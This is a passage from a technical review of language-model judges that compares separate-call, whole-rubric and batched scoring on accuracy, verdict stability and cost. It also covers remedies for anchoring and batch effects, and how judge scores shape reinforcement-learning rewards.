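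Whole-rubric calls were more accurate in 13 of the 27 combinations and less accurate in 11. With so many comparisons, some large differences will occur by chance. After correction for this, the two gains on the learner essays remain significant, but Luna's loss on the forum answers remains significant in only one of two tests. Without the essays, the overall changes are −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, none clearly different from zero.

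The gains on the essays came partly from Luna scoring less severely. Its separate scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human raters' scores, and its whole-rubric scores averaged 1.05 levels below. From separate to whole-rubric scoring, its accuracy rose from 13.2 to 30.6 percent on syntax and from 12.0 to 26.0 percent on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6 to 32.6 percent on cohesion. Anchoring could produce this pattern if cohesion had the highest separate scores, because it would pull the cohesion scores down and the others up. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether this happened.

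Many individual verdicts did change:

| Verdicts that differ | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls and whole rubric | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Two identical whole-rubric runs | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Excess over a rerun, in points | 9.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |

The last two rows cover only the tenth of the texts that the judges scored again, so the excess isn't exactly the difference between the first two rows. Most criteria had several levels, and a change of one level counts as a different verdict. The runs with separate calls took place eight days before the others, so an unannounced update to a model could have caused some of the changes.

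Separate calls were not clearly more repeatable either. Two runs of Luna with separate calls agreed on 86.6 percent of 82 verdicts on the sets with graded levels, and two whole-rubric runs agreed on 83.7 percent of 392, but the sample for separate calls is too small to show which procedure is more repeatable.

The choice of procedure therefore matters little to a team that reports average accuracy with models like these, but it matters more to a student whose chemistry answer gets a different mark. On the chemistry answers, 11.8 percent of Luna's verdicts depended on the procedure or on chance, compared with 5.3 percent that changed in a small rerun.

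Accuracy also doesn't measure halo. Suppose an essay's total is the sum of five scores, each with an error variance of σ². If the errors are independent, the total's error variance is 5σ². If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the total's error variance is 5σ² × (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 11σ², more than twice as large, although each score is as accurate as before. Anyone who uses totals should therefore compare the correlations between criteria as well as the accuracy.

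### What five times as many requests cost

Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests, but the cost rose much less:

| Cost of the 5,003 verdicts | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Whole-rubric calls | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Ratio | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

For a thousand verdicts, Luna cost about 37 cents with separate calls and 20 cents with whole-rubric calls.

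Output accounted for most of the cost because the models reasoned before answering and explained every verdict. A judge has to reason about and explain each criterion whether or not the criteria share a prompt, so whole-rubric calls reduced output by only 29 to 34 percent. They cut input to about a third, although each prompt was longer because it contained all the criteria.

Caching also narrowed the gap for Luna and DeepSeek. Providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when another request starts with exactly the same text. Without this discount, Luna's ratio would have been 2.36 instead of 1.82. Gemini reported no cached tokens, yet its ratio was only 1.79.

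Putting the essay before the criterion might have saved more. The criterion came first in each request, so two requests about the same essay differed before the essay began, and Luna's provider charged for the essay again each time. With the order reversed, the essay would be part of the shared prefix, which the provider could reuse if it were long enough to store.

The cost ratio depends on the number of criteria. For Gemini, it was 1.33 on the health replies, which had about two criteria each, and 2.47 on whole conversations, which had ten. DeepSeek's ratio may be low partly because the service that handled its requests sent the two runs to different mixes of providers. At DeepSeek's list prices, separate calls would have cost 1.56 times as much as whole-rubric calls.

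### Batched and separate decisions on the same items

Replacing a batch of items with separate calls makes more difference, at least with small judges. Xie and Alanwar had judges grade every harm comment and short answer both alone and in batches. On average, 16.0 percent of items got a different decision in a random batch of 25 than in a separate call. The figure ranged from 10.9 to 19.8 percent across the five smaller judges and two tasks.

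Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16 percent of decisions differed from those made in separate calls, compared with 12 to 23 percent with fifty items. Using a larger judge didn't reliably solve the problem either, since Qwen3-32B changed 17.0 percent of its harm decisions when it graded the comments in batches.

If batching only added random variation, a majority vote over many batches should recover most of the decisions made in separate calls. The researchers graded each item in fifteen independent batches to test this. The majority still differed from the separate call for 12.6 percent of the items, so fifteen times as much grading removed only about a fifth of the disagreement.

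Two invented comments show why. The judge flags both of them when it reads them alone:

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random batches in which the judge flags it | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that one batch disagrees with the separate call | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that a majority of fifteen disagrees | 0.4% | 95% |

Voting removes the occasional disagreement with the separate call on comment A, because the batches usually agree with it. On comment B the batches usually disagree with the separate call, so voting makes disagreement almost certain. Most of the disagreement that Xie and Alanwar measured is systematic, like that on comment B.

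Such differences could arise if a judge becomes stricter or more lenient overall in batches. To remove this cause, the researchers moved the cutoff so that batches produced as many positive decisions as separate calls. The majority decision across fifteen batches still differed from the separate call's decision for 10.4 percent of the items. The new cutoff removed about half of the disagreement only for two judges on the harm task.

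Separate calls don't necessarily give the right decisions. When a separate call and the majority of the batches disagreed on an item, the human label matched the majority more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of judge and task, and 83 percent of the time in one of those four. After the change of cutoff, a separate call disagreed with the majority decision of thirteen batches about as often as an additional batch did (10.4 against 11.0 percent).

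Separate calls give every item the same context, though they aren't a uniquely accurate way to measure an item. Two identical comments will get the same decision apart from random variation, and a moderator who reviews a complaint can repeat the decision without finding the other 24 comments in a batch.

### The price of sending items separately

Separate calls repeat the instructions for every item, but caching makes the repetition cheap. Let S be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L the number in one item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar calculate the input cost per item, in tokens at the normal price, as

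- cS + L for a separate call with cached instructions
- S/k + L for a batch without caching
- cS/k + L for a batch with cached instructions

For example, suppose the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, each item is 200 tokens, a batch has 25 items, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The last column uses $0.20 per million input tokens, which was Luna's price without caching.

| Procedure | Calculation | Input tokens per item | Input cost of a million items |
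|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no cache | 2,000 + 200 | 2,200 | $440 |
| Separate, cached | 0.1 × 2,000 + 200 | 400 | $80 |
| Batch, no cache | 2,000 / 25 + 200 | 280 | $56 |
| Batch, cached | 0.1 × 2,000 / 25 + 200 | 208 | $41.60 |

Separate calls cost almost eight times as much as an uncached batch without caching, and 1.4 times as much with it. Cached separate calls are cheaper than an uncached batch when c is less than 1/k, which here means a batch of fewer than ten items. They always cost more than a cached batch, by c(1 − 1/k)S per item, or 192 tokens in the example.

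The saving requires all the shared text, including the request for a verdict, to come before the item. Anthropic charges at most a tenth of the normal price for reading cached tokens, as does OpenAI for models from GPT-5.6 onward. But the shortest prefix they will cache is between 512 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so 2,000 tokens of instructions would be too short for some models. Teams that run a model on their own servers can reuse a prefix of any length with almost no extra computation. A separate call then takes little more computation than the item's 200 tokens require, which is less than an uncached batch takes per item.

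The formula leaves out output costs and the one-time cost of storing the prefix. When the output is a single digit, input costs matter most. If each verdict instead needed 100 tokens of explanation at six times the input price, every procedure would cost the equivalent of another 600 input tokens per item. Cached separate calls would then cost the equivalent of 1,000 input tokens per item and cached batches 808, making separate calls 24 percent more expensive.

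### Isolating items inside one prompt

A model can also process many items together without letting them influence each other. Language models combine information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention. When the model processes a token, it can normally draw on every token before it. An attention mask blocks some of these connections. To isolate the items in a batch, the mask lets each item and its verdict use only the instructions and that item:

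| The model processes | Instructions | Item 1 and its verdict | Item 2 and its verdict | Item 3 and its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 and its verdict | Visible | Visible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Item 2 and its verdict | Visible | Blocked | Visible | Blocked |
| Item 3 and its verdict | Visible | Blocked | Blocked | Visible |

The verdict on item 3 then can't depend on the texts of items 1 and 2 or on their verdicts.

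Xie and Alanwar set two further conditions for complete isolation. An item's label must not show its place in the prompt, since "c14" differs from "c1" even if the texts are the same. The position numbers that mark where each token stands must not depend on the item's place either. For instance, every item can start at the first number after the instructions, as if it were the only item in the prompt.

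The verdicts have to be isolated as well as the texts. Some earlier methods keep the items from influencing each other while the model reads them, but let the model use all of them when it writes its answer. If a judge writes its verdicts this way, each verdict can still depend on the other texts and on earlier verdicts.

With full isolation, the model does the same calculation for each item as it would in a separate call with the same wording, apart from small rounding differences. It therefore makes the same mistakes, including any halo effect that comes from the text. The method also works for a rubric if the essay is in the shared part and each criterion shares its own block with its verdict.

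A custom mask requires control over how the model runs, so it is mainly an option for open-weight models. Even with those, it may save little extra computation, because a server that reuses cached instructions across separate requests already avoids most of the repeated work.

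## Remedies when scores must share a context

Separate calls and attention masks aren't always possible. A team may depend on a commercial tool that sends comments in batches, or it may want the old score in the prompt so that the judge can comment on a draft's progress. Researchers have tested several ways to weaken the influence of a shared context, but none reliably restores the verdicts a judge would give if it judged each item separately, and one increased the influence of an earlier score.

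### Telling the judge to ignore earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt with GPT-4.1 on a single summarisation text. One was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The other was an instruction to analyse the text step by step, one rubric criterion at a time, before scoring. For each version of the prompt, they made 100 calls without an earlier score and 100 with each of four planted scores between 1.0 and 3.9.

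| Prompt | Average without earlier score | Average with earlier score | Shift | Rise per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Neither addition reduced the shift. With step-by-step reasoning, the shift grew because scores rose when the prompt contained no earlier score, while the average with an earlier score hardly changed. The new score also followed the old one about twice as closely. On the fitted lines, a planted score of 1.0 gives 3.42 with the ordinary prompt and 3.08 with step-by-step reasoning, and a planted 3.9 gives 4.20 and 4.55, respectively. The judge may use its analysis to justify the old score, though the experiment doesn't show this.

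With the warning, the text gets about 4.04 as a revision, whatever its old score was. That is still almost half a point less than it would get as a new submission.

The warning worked better on the compliance messages, where all the planted labels were wrong. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly with and without a planted label.

| Prompt | 219 messages the old classifier got right | 222 messages it got wrong |
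|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% → 68.5% | 21.6% → 11.3% |
| Step by step | 68.0% → 62.6% | 36.9% → 22.5% |
| Warning | 74.4% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 22.5% |

On the first group, accuracy fell by 7.76 points with the ordinary prompt and 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning, and did not change with the warning. The lack of change is a net result, with an interval of about ±5 points. Seven correct answers still switched to the planted label, so at least seven wrong ones became correct. Over both groups, the judge lost 40 correct answers to the wrong labels with the ordinary prompt, 44 with step-by-step reasoning and 16 with the warning.

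The two results are compatible if an earlier verdict affects the judge both through its content and through the fact that someone has already judged the text. The warning seems to weaken the effect of the content. On a numerical scale, the existence of an earlier verdict can still lower every score, for instance because the judge is harsher on rejected work. With three labels, it doesn't favor any particular label, and the revision note alone barely changed the number of corrections. Most of the damage in the label task probably came from following the earlier label, which a warning can reduce. But the difference could also have come from the material, since one result comes from a single text and the other from one company's messages.

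The warning added 6 percent to the tokens per call, and step-by-step reasoning added 18 percent. Both add few enough tokens for a team to test them on its own data, which is advisable because their results were as uneven as those of prompts that assign the judge a personality.

### Voting over reordered batches

Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024), in *BatchPrompt*, proposed grading the same batch several times in different random orders and taking the majority verdict on each item. To limit the extra computation, they also had the model mark each answer as confident or not. An item leaves the batch once it has received the same confident answer twice in a row.

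They tested voting on 320 yes-or-no questions about short passages. In batches of 64, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 72.8 percent with one order to 86.3 percent with nine, compared with 90.6 percent on separate questions. In batches of 32, it rose from 87.8 to 90.9 percent. GPT-3.5 improved from 70.0 to 77.8 percent in batches of 32, still well below its 86.8 percent on separate questions. A majority vote can only correct an item if the model answers it correctly in most of the orders.

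These figures don't show how many individual answers still get a grade that depends on their batch. To measure this, Xie and Alanwar randomly divided the answers into batches in two different ways and had their five smaller judges grade every batch in nine orders. Taking the majority grade across three orders left 71 to 76 percent of the flips, where an answer's grade changed between the two divisions. Five orders left 60 to 69 percent, and nine left 52 to 60 percent.

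Averaging an item's scores over different orders removes only the influences that vary with order. Reordering changes the item's position and the sequence of its neighbours, but the neighbours stay the same. A mild comment that shares a prompt with 24 threats does so in every order.

The other part is the square-root relation between flips and the variance that the context contributes. Let M be the share of this variance that comes from membership, and v the fraction of the rest that remains after voting. The share of flips left is then roughly

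√(M + (1 − M) × v)

Averaging the judge's nine scores would give v = 1/9. A majority vote gives a larger v because it discards how far each score is from the cutoff. It passes an item exactly when the median score passes, and the median of nine normally distributed scores varies more than their mean, with v = 0.166. Xie and Alanwar put M at 0.17 on average, so the share of flips left after nine votes should be √(0.17 + 0.83 × 0.166) = 0.55, close to the 56 percent they measured. If membership had no effect (M = 0), nine votes would still leave about 41 percent of the flips. With M = 0.17, an unlimited number of orders would leave about the same share.

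Early stopping doesn't remove the effect of which items share a batch either. If the judge gives two confident answers in the same batch, it has seen the same other items both times, and it may give the opposite answer just as confidently in a different batch.

Voting also eliminates the savings from batching. In the earlier price example, grading a cached batch of 25 in just two orders costs more than making separate cached calls.

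Frohmann and colleagues averaged the scores from ten orderings instead of counting votes. They shuffled all 100 documents before dividing them into prompts, so the documents that shared a prompt changed as well as their order. For an untrained Qwen3-4B, the average overlap between the sets of documents it kept rose from 0.44 to 0.71, but the method took ten times as much computation.

### Changing the order or the mix of items

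Temkit recommends interleaving items that probably deserve a "yes" with items that probably deserve a "no". In its test, three models judged all 21 items of a task in one conversation that kept their own earlier answers. When the seven clearly good items came first, followed by the borderline ones and then the clearly bad ones, the share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 by position 14. Temkit attributes this rise to the models' accumulating answers.

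A judge with no memory would produce the same rise. It would seldom reject the clearly good items and always reject the clearly bad ones, which begin just where the share reaches 1.0. The interleaved version showed no rise, and an unbiased judge would be expected to show none either. According to an appendix to the paper, the design can't separate an item's position from its difficulty, so the test doesn't establish drift.

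Comparing the answers with those from clean conversations is more informative, and on that measure interleaving did worse on average. The mean bias score was −0.015 in the sorted version, indistinguishable from zero, and −0.116 in the interleaved one (d of −0.07 and −0.46). Opposite shifts early and late in the sorted list may have cancelled out. Running the list both from good to bad and from bad to good, and comparing each item with its own clean verdict, would show whether they did.

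An even mix may also fail to make a history neutral. In Temkit's main experiment, balanced histories changed answers about as much as mostly-"no" ones. The June version of the paper adds a control that replaces the 50 judged items with 50 trivia questions, such as the capital of France. With trivia, the average bias score on code review shrank from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect of a balanced history on these two models therefore came from its judgments, even though they were evenly split.

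Random order is still useful for comparing groups. If essays arrive sorted by school, one school's essays may always follow a stronger school's. Shuffling makes this disadvantage random rather than systematic, although each essay's score still depends on its neighbours.

The mix of documents or questions within each prompt can also affect accuracy. Search systems often divide a ranked list of 100 documents into five prompts of 20, so that the most promising documents are judged against each other. Frohmann and colleagues instead assigned documents to prompts in rotation, giving every prompt a similar mix. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, ranking quality (nDCG@10) rose from 0.370 to 0.422, presumably because a given grade now meant about the same in every prompt. The decisions were no more stable, with an overlap of 0.44 both before and after. Cheng and colleagues had less success with batches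 of deliberately similar or varied questions. They suspect that mistakes in early answers spread to later ones.

### Smaller batches

Smaller batches can prevent large losses of accuracy. GPT-4 answered 72.8 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly in batches of 64 but 89.1 percent in batches of 16. Cheng and colleagues found that three or four questions per prompt often worked well.

Individual decisions are harder to protect. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, most of the difference between separate calls and batches of fifty already appeared with five items per prompt. In the price example, a batch of five costs 240 tokens per item with caching. Without caching it costs 600, which is more than a cached separate call.

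Temkit suggests a compromise in which only the items a model is uncertain about get their own calls. These items are hard to identify in advance. Temkit, like Xie and Alanwar, measured uncertainty when the model judged an item alone, so a team that followed this procedure would already have made the separate call. Depending on the judge and the task, between 2 and 48 percent of the harm comments and short answers counted as uncertain. Batching also changed scores among the other items.

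### Moving the cutoff

If a judge flags fewer items in batches than in separate calls, a team can lower the batch cutoff until both methods flag the same share of a sample. This requires no human labels. It corrects a shift that affects all items alike, such as Gemma-4's tendency to flag far fewer comments in batches.

Adjusting the cutoff can't correct changes in how the judge ranks the items. Suppose a judge scores comment A at 2.4 and comment B at 1.8 when it reads each alone, so a cutoff of 2 flags only A. In a batch, A gets 1.7 and B gets 2.2. Any cutoff low enough to flag A again will also flag B.

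Changes of this second kind seem to be more common. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, a new cutoff removed at most about half of the disagreement with separate calls. For the commercial model that moderates Chinese comments, it barely changed the share of decisions that differed from those made in separate calls, which went from 6.5 to 6.6 percent on one test set and from 8.9 to 8.6 percent on the other.

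### Training a judge to ignore order

Frohmann and colleagues trained models to give a document the same score wherever it appears. In each training step, the model scores the same 20 documents in two random orders. If a document gets scores s₁ and s₂ with average s̄, and its target score is t, the training minimises

(s₁ − t)² + λ × ((s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)²) / 2

averaged over the documents. The second term penalises disagreement between the two orders, and λ sets its weight. The first term is necessary because a model could satisfy the second by giving every document the same score. The targets come from the untrained model itself, so the method needs no human labels and no stronger teacher.

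The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B when the same material appears in different orders. The last two columns show how often a second model's answer changed and how often the scorer chose a different pair of good and bad responses for training another model.

| Version | Overlap of documents kept | Answers changed | Training pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.44 | 22% | 88% |
| Trained on one order | 0.66 | 18% | 87% |
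| Trained on shuffled orders, no penalty | 0.76 | 16% | 71% |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.84 | 13% | 66% |

With one order per query, the model trained with the penalty kept more consistent sets than the untrained model did after averaging ten orders. In all 12 models the researchers tried, document order also mattered less after this training than after training on one order. The rankings again moved less when the researchers replaced some candidate documents, a change the training had not covered. But two thirds of the training pairs still changed, so the method reduces order dependence without removing it.

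It is also unclear whether this training would reduce anchoring, because the prompts contained placeholders instead of real earlier grades. A researcher could vary the planted grades between the two versions of a prompt and penalise disagreement in the same way, but the study did not test this. The method requires access to the model's weights, and training the main model took about 90 hours of GPU time.

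### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Temkit suggests two statistical corrections for judges that must keep a history, but tests neither. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) corrects a model's general preference for one answer, such as "no". The method averages the log probability the model assigns to each option across about 100 calibration questions, chosen so that each option is correct equally often. Subtracting these averages from the log probabilities for a new question removes the preference. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on one set of reading questions from 59 to 88 percent, but it made almost no difference on several other question sets.

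The method could correct for a history that shifts all scores equally but, like a new cutoff, not for one that raises some scores and lowers others. The correction also has to match the prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one prompt format to another, only 10 percent kept at least 80 percent of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Every batch or conversation is a different prompt, so a team might need to recalibrate for each one, which would take far more calls than judging the items separately. Frohmann and colleagues tested a related calibration method, CapCal, on batches of documents. It left ranking quality almost unchanged and did not make the decisions more stable.

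The other suggestion is the B-score of Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*. They asked a model the same question 30 times in separate calls and 30 times in one conversation where it could see its previous answers. The score is the difference between an answer's two frequencies:

B-score = share in separate calls − share in the conversation

When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 in about 70 percent of separate calls but only about 10 percent of the time when asked repeatedly in one conversation. The B-score is the difference between these two rates, here roughly 0.6. A high B-score suggests that the model favours an answer without good reason. Using the score to decide which answers to accept improved those decisions by 2.9 percentage points on common benchmarks.

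Vo and colleagues treat the conversation as the less biased condition, but a team worried about anchoring on earlier verdicts would trust the separate calls more. The history in their conversations consists of answers to the same question, so it doesn't show how verdicts on other items affect a new verdict. A team that has already made 30 separate calls about an item also no longer needs to correct the verdict that item got in a batch.

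| Remedy | What it targets | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Response to an earlier verdict | Score shift −0.457 instead of −0.429; accuracy loss on labels 0 instead of 7.76 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Reliance on the earlier verdict | Score shift −0.633; no clear gain on labels |
| Voting over nine orders | Slot and order | 52–60% of flips between batches remain |
| Interleaving | Runs of similar verdicts | No demonstrated benefit |
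| Batches of five | Number of neighbours | 9–16% of decisions still differ from separate calls |
| New cutoff | Overall strictness | Removes half of the disagreement at best |
| Order-consistency training | Order | Overlap 0.84 instead of 0.66; effect on anchoring untested |
| Probability correction, B-score | General preference for an answer | Untested against earlier verdicts |

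## Scoring together on purpose, and the effect on training rewards

Other texts in a prompt can also improve a judge's scoring, because they give it something to compare each text with. A judge that reads each text alone often uses only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges rated single answers from 1 to 10. Answers known to be the better of two nearly always got high scores, often above 8, but the worse answers scored only slightly lower.

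### BatchEval

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) make the best-known early argument for joint scoring in *BatchEval*. Their example is two texts that people would rate 2.2 and 1.8. A judge that scores them separately may give both a 2, while one that scores them together can identify the better text.

Their method puts ten texts in a prompt. The judge analyses all ten, then gives each a score, with decimals allowed. After each round, the software regroups the texts so that every batch includes both high-scoring and low-scoring texts. A text's final score is its average over five rounds.

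The table shows how well GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings of chatbot replies. Each of the last four rows gives the result with one part of the method changed.

| Procedure | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate calls, average of 20 runs | 0.682 |
| Separate calls with worked examples | 0.700 |
| BatchEval | 0.752 |
| Whole-number scores | 0.739 |
| Random batches | 0.731 |
| Each text analysed and scored in turn | 0.728 |
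| Texts of similar quality in each batch | 0.671 |

Batches of similar texts did slightly worse than separate calls. If a judge spreads its scores over the range of quality in each batch, it will score some texts in a strong batch too low and some in a weak batch too high. Mixed batches reduce this problem, which may also be why Frohmann and colleagues got better rankings when every prompt contained a similar mix of documents.

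Across four kinds of text, BatchEval's correlation with human ratings was 10.5 percent higher than the best competing method's, at 64 percent of the cost. The competing methods averaged 20 runs and BatchEval only five, so the saving depends on the number of runs. Separate calls would also have cost less with fewer runs.

Averaging a text's scores from different batches also makes some use of the batch's influence. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the scores minus their variance. Suppose a text deserves a 3. If it gets a 4 in both of two batches, the average is off by 1. If it gets a 2 in one and a 4 in the other, each score is still off by 1, but the average is correct. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores varied more across changing batches than across repeated separate calls, and that the individual scores from the batches were also more accurate.

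The gain was smaller with weaker judges. GPT-3.5's correlation on whole conversations rose only from 0.696 to 0.706, and Llama-2-13B benefited only from batches of two or three.

Later results are mixed. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, says that evaluating several items in one batch often makes the results worse. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested BatchEval with GPT-4o on 450 answers to programming tasks:

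| Task | One separate call | BatchEval | Average of 20 separate runs (G-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.791 | 0.813 | 0.771 |
| Writing code | 0.570 | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Summarising code | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.262 |

These are again Pearson correlations with human scores. For writing code, averaging separate runs helped as much as BatchEval, so the gain there may have little to do with comparing answers. The paper calls the improvement from such methods marginal.

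Some newer systems still score answers together. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) shows each judge three answers at a time, in both orders, and rotates the groups so that every answer gets six scores to average. The stated reason is that judges tend to repeat certain scores when they see one answer at a time.

### Breaking ties between comments

Ties also explain why the four larger judges in Xie and Alanwar had a higher AUROC on harm when they rated comments in batches. The judges put 36 to 52 percent of comments on level 3 of the harm scale when rating them alone, but only 21 to 39 percent when rating them in batches.

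A judge's probabilities can also break these ties. Suppose the judge gives level 3 a probability of 0.9 for one comment and 0.6 for another, and gives the remaining probability to level 2. It writes a 3 for both, but the expected levels are 2.9 and 2.6.

| Judge | AUROC of written level, alone | AUROC of written level, in batches | Change in AUROC of expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.793 | 0.804 | −0.011 |
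| Qwen3-32B | 0.760 | 0.815 | +0.012 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.837 | 0.869 | +0.012 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.800 | 0.857 | −0.001 |

With expected levels, the advantage of batches largely disappears. The judges could already distinguish many of the comments when they read them alone, but they gave them the same single-digit score. A team with access to the probabilities can therefore get most of the benefit by scoring each comment in a separate call, which avoids decisions that change from batch to batch.

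### How scores become rewards

Developers also use judges to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) applies it to rubric scores with the formula

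advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Only the differences within a group count, so a judge that gives every answer an extra point has no effect.

The next example is calculated from the mixing rule, not measured in an experiment. Four answers would get 6, 7, 5 and 4 in separate calls. In a shared call, each score after the first is 0.7 times its separate value plus 0.3 times the first score.

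| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Shared score | 6 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Shared score, rounded | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Advantage, separate | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Advantage, shared | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Advantage, shared and rounded | 0.30 | 1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The gap between B and D shrinks from 3 points to 2.1. But every difference shrinks by the same 30 percent, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages. The shrinkage matters if the judge can only give whole numbers, because C and D then tie, and training discourages C twice as strongly as it should. It also reduces the influence of the judge's scores if training subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, or adds the scores to another reward, such as one for a correct final answer.

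If each score instead moves toward the one just before it, the order can change too. For example, an answer worth 5 gets 6.2 after a 9, while an answer worth 6 gets 5.4 after a 4. Rescaling the group's scores cannot restore the correct order.

In the extreme case, the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, so its scores contribute nothing. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a reward combining a judge's score with a check on whether the solution works then ranks the answers by the check alone. The same is approximately true if the judge's scores are nearly constant within the group.

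### When rubric weights lose their effect

When the score for one criterion influences the score for another, it can change what a rubric rewards. This example is also derived from the mixing rule. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1, and the judge scores style first.

| | Accurate but clumsy answer | Fluent but less accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy, separate call | 9 | 6 |
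| Weighted average, separate calls | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Accuracy, after the style score | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Weighted average, shared call | 6.15 | 7.9 |

With separate calls, training favours the accurate answer. In the shared call, both answers get the same accuracy score, so training favours the fluent one for its style.

Let A and S stand for the separate accuracy and style scores. The weighted sum should be 3A + S, but when the judge scores style first in a shared call, the sum becomes 3(0.7A + 0.3S) + S = 2.1A + 1.9S. The two qualities now count almost equally, as they might in a single overall grade. If the first score had a stronger pull, the weights would matter even less, and if every criterion repeated the first score, the weights would have no effect. If the judge scores accuracy first, the sum becomes 3.3A + 0.7S, which gives accuracy more influence than the rubric specifies.

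### Training with whole-rubric rewards

Zhang and colleagues, whose small judge was less accurate when it read the whole rubric, also compared training rewards from separate calls with those from whole-rubric calls. They trained two models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using eight answers per question. Each answer's reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as met. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on test questions, with full marks being 1.

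Each row of the table averages the results for the two trained models, and the test scores are also averaged over two test sets. The value before each arrow is for separate calls, and the value after it is for whole-rubric calls.

| Judge and subject | Pairs of answers with equal rewards | Groups in which all rewards were equal | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | 29% → 60% | 4% → 30% | 0.437 → 0.420 |
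| Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | 37% → 40% | 8% → 9% | 0.245 → 0.238 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science | 31% → 34% | 5% → 7% | 0.449 → 0.445 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 33% → 34% | 5% → 6% | 0.255 → 0.251 |

Whole-rubric calls led to a lower test score in 10 of 16 comparisons and a higher one in the other 6. The average loss was about 0.008, or 2 percent of the average score. The paper states in one summary that whole-rubric calls reduced downstream performance and in another that they had limited downstream impact, and the average result supports the second description.

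The loss was 0.012 with the smaller judge and 0.004 with GPT-OSS-20B. Some individual losses were too large to be explained by variation between training runs. With the smaller judge, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on one science test fell from 0.516 to 0.494, while repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.005. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned from a judge of the same size, two scores were higher and two were lower.

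The average loss was largest where ties increased most, which was with the small judge on science questions. Nearly a third of the groups there had eight equal rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. The loss was still only 0.017, which suggests that the remaining groups contained enough information to learn from. The result might be different with longer training, or with questions where good answers are rarer.

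When Zhang and colleagues replaced yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, still in separate calls, ties became less common in all eight settings, and test scores rose by about 0.007 on average. They did not test ratings in calls that score the whole rubric at once, where earlier ratings could influence later ones and offset some of the gain.

This experiment doesn't measure the pull in the two derivations, because each answer was still scored in its own call and no answer's score could influence another's. The small judge's greater leniency with whole rubrics may also explain many of the ties.

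### Ranking a whole group in one call

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, let a judge see several answers to the same problem during training. Their model solved problems that included images, and a program checked its final answers. Some correct answers came with reasoning that supported a different conclusion, so the researchers added a reward for good reasoning.

In one version, GPT-OSS-20B scored the reasoning of each answer separately. In the other, it read all the correct answers to a problem together and ranked them, with ties allowed. An answer earned one point for each answer ranked below it and half a point for each tie. The software divided the total by the number of other correct answers, then subtracted the group's average. If A ranks first, B and C tie for second, and D comes last, the extra rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

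The main measure was the share of test problems with both a correct answer and reasoning that supported it. This share was 47.4 percent with no reward for reasoning, 52.3 percent with separate scores and 54.7 percent with ranking. More than half of the gain from separate scores to ranking came from one of the five test sets, where the share rose from 63.8 to 70.8 percent.

The judge gives a ranking instead of a series of numbers, so it has no earlier score to anchor on and cannot compress the rewards into a narrow range. The order in which it reads the answers could still affect the ranking. The two versions also turned judgments into rewards differently, so some of the improvement may have come from the new reward formula rather than the comparison.

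### When earlier labels become examples

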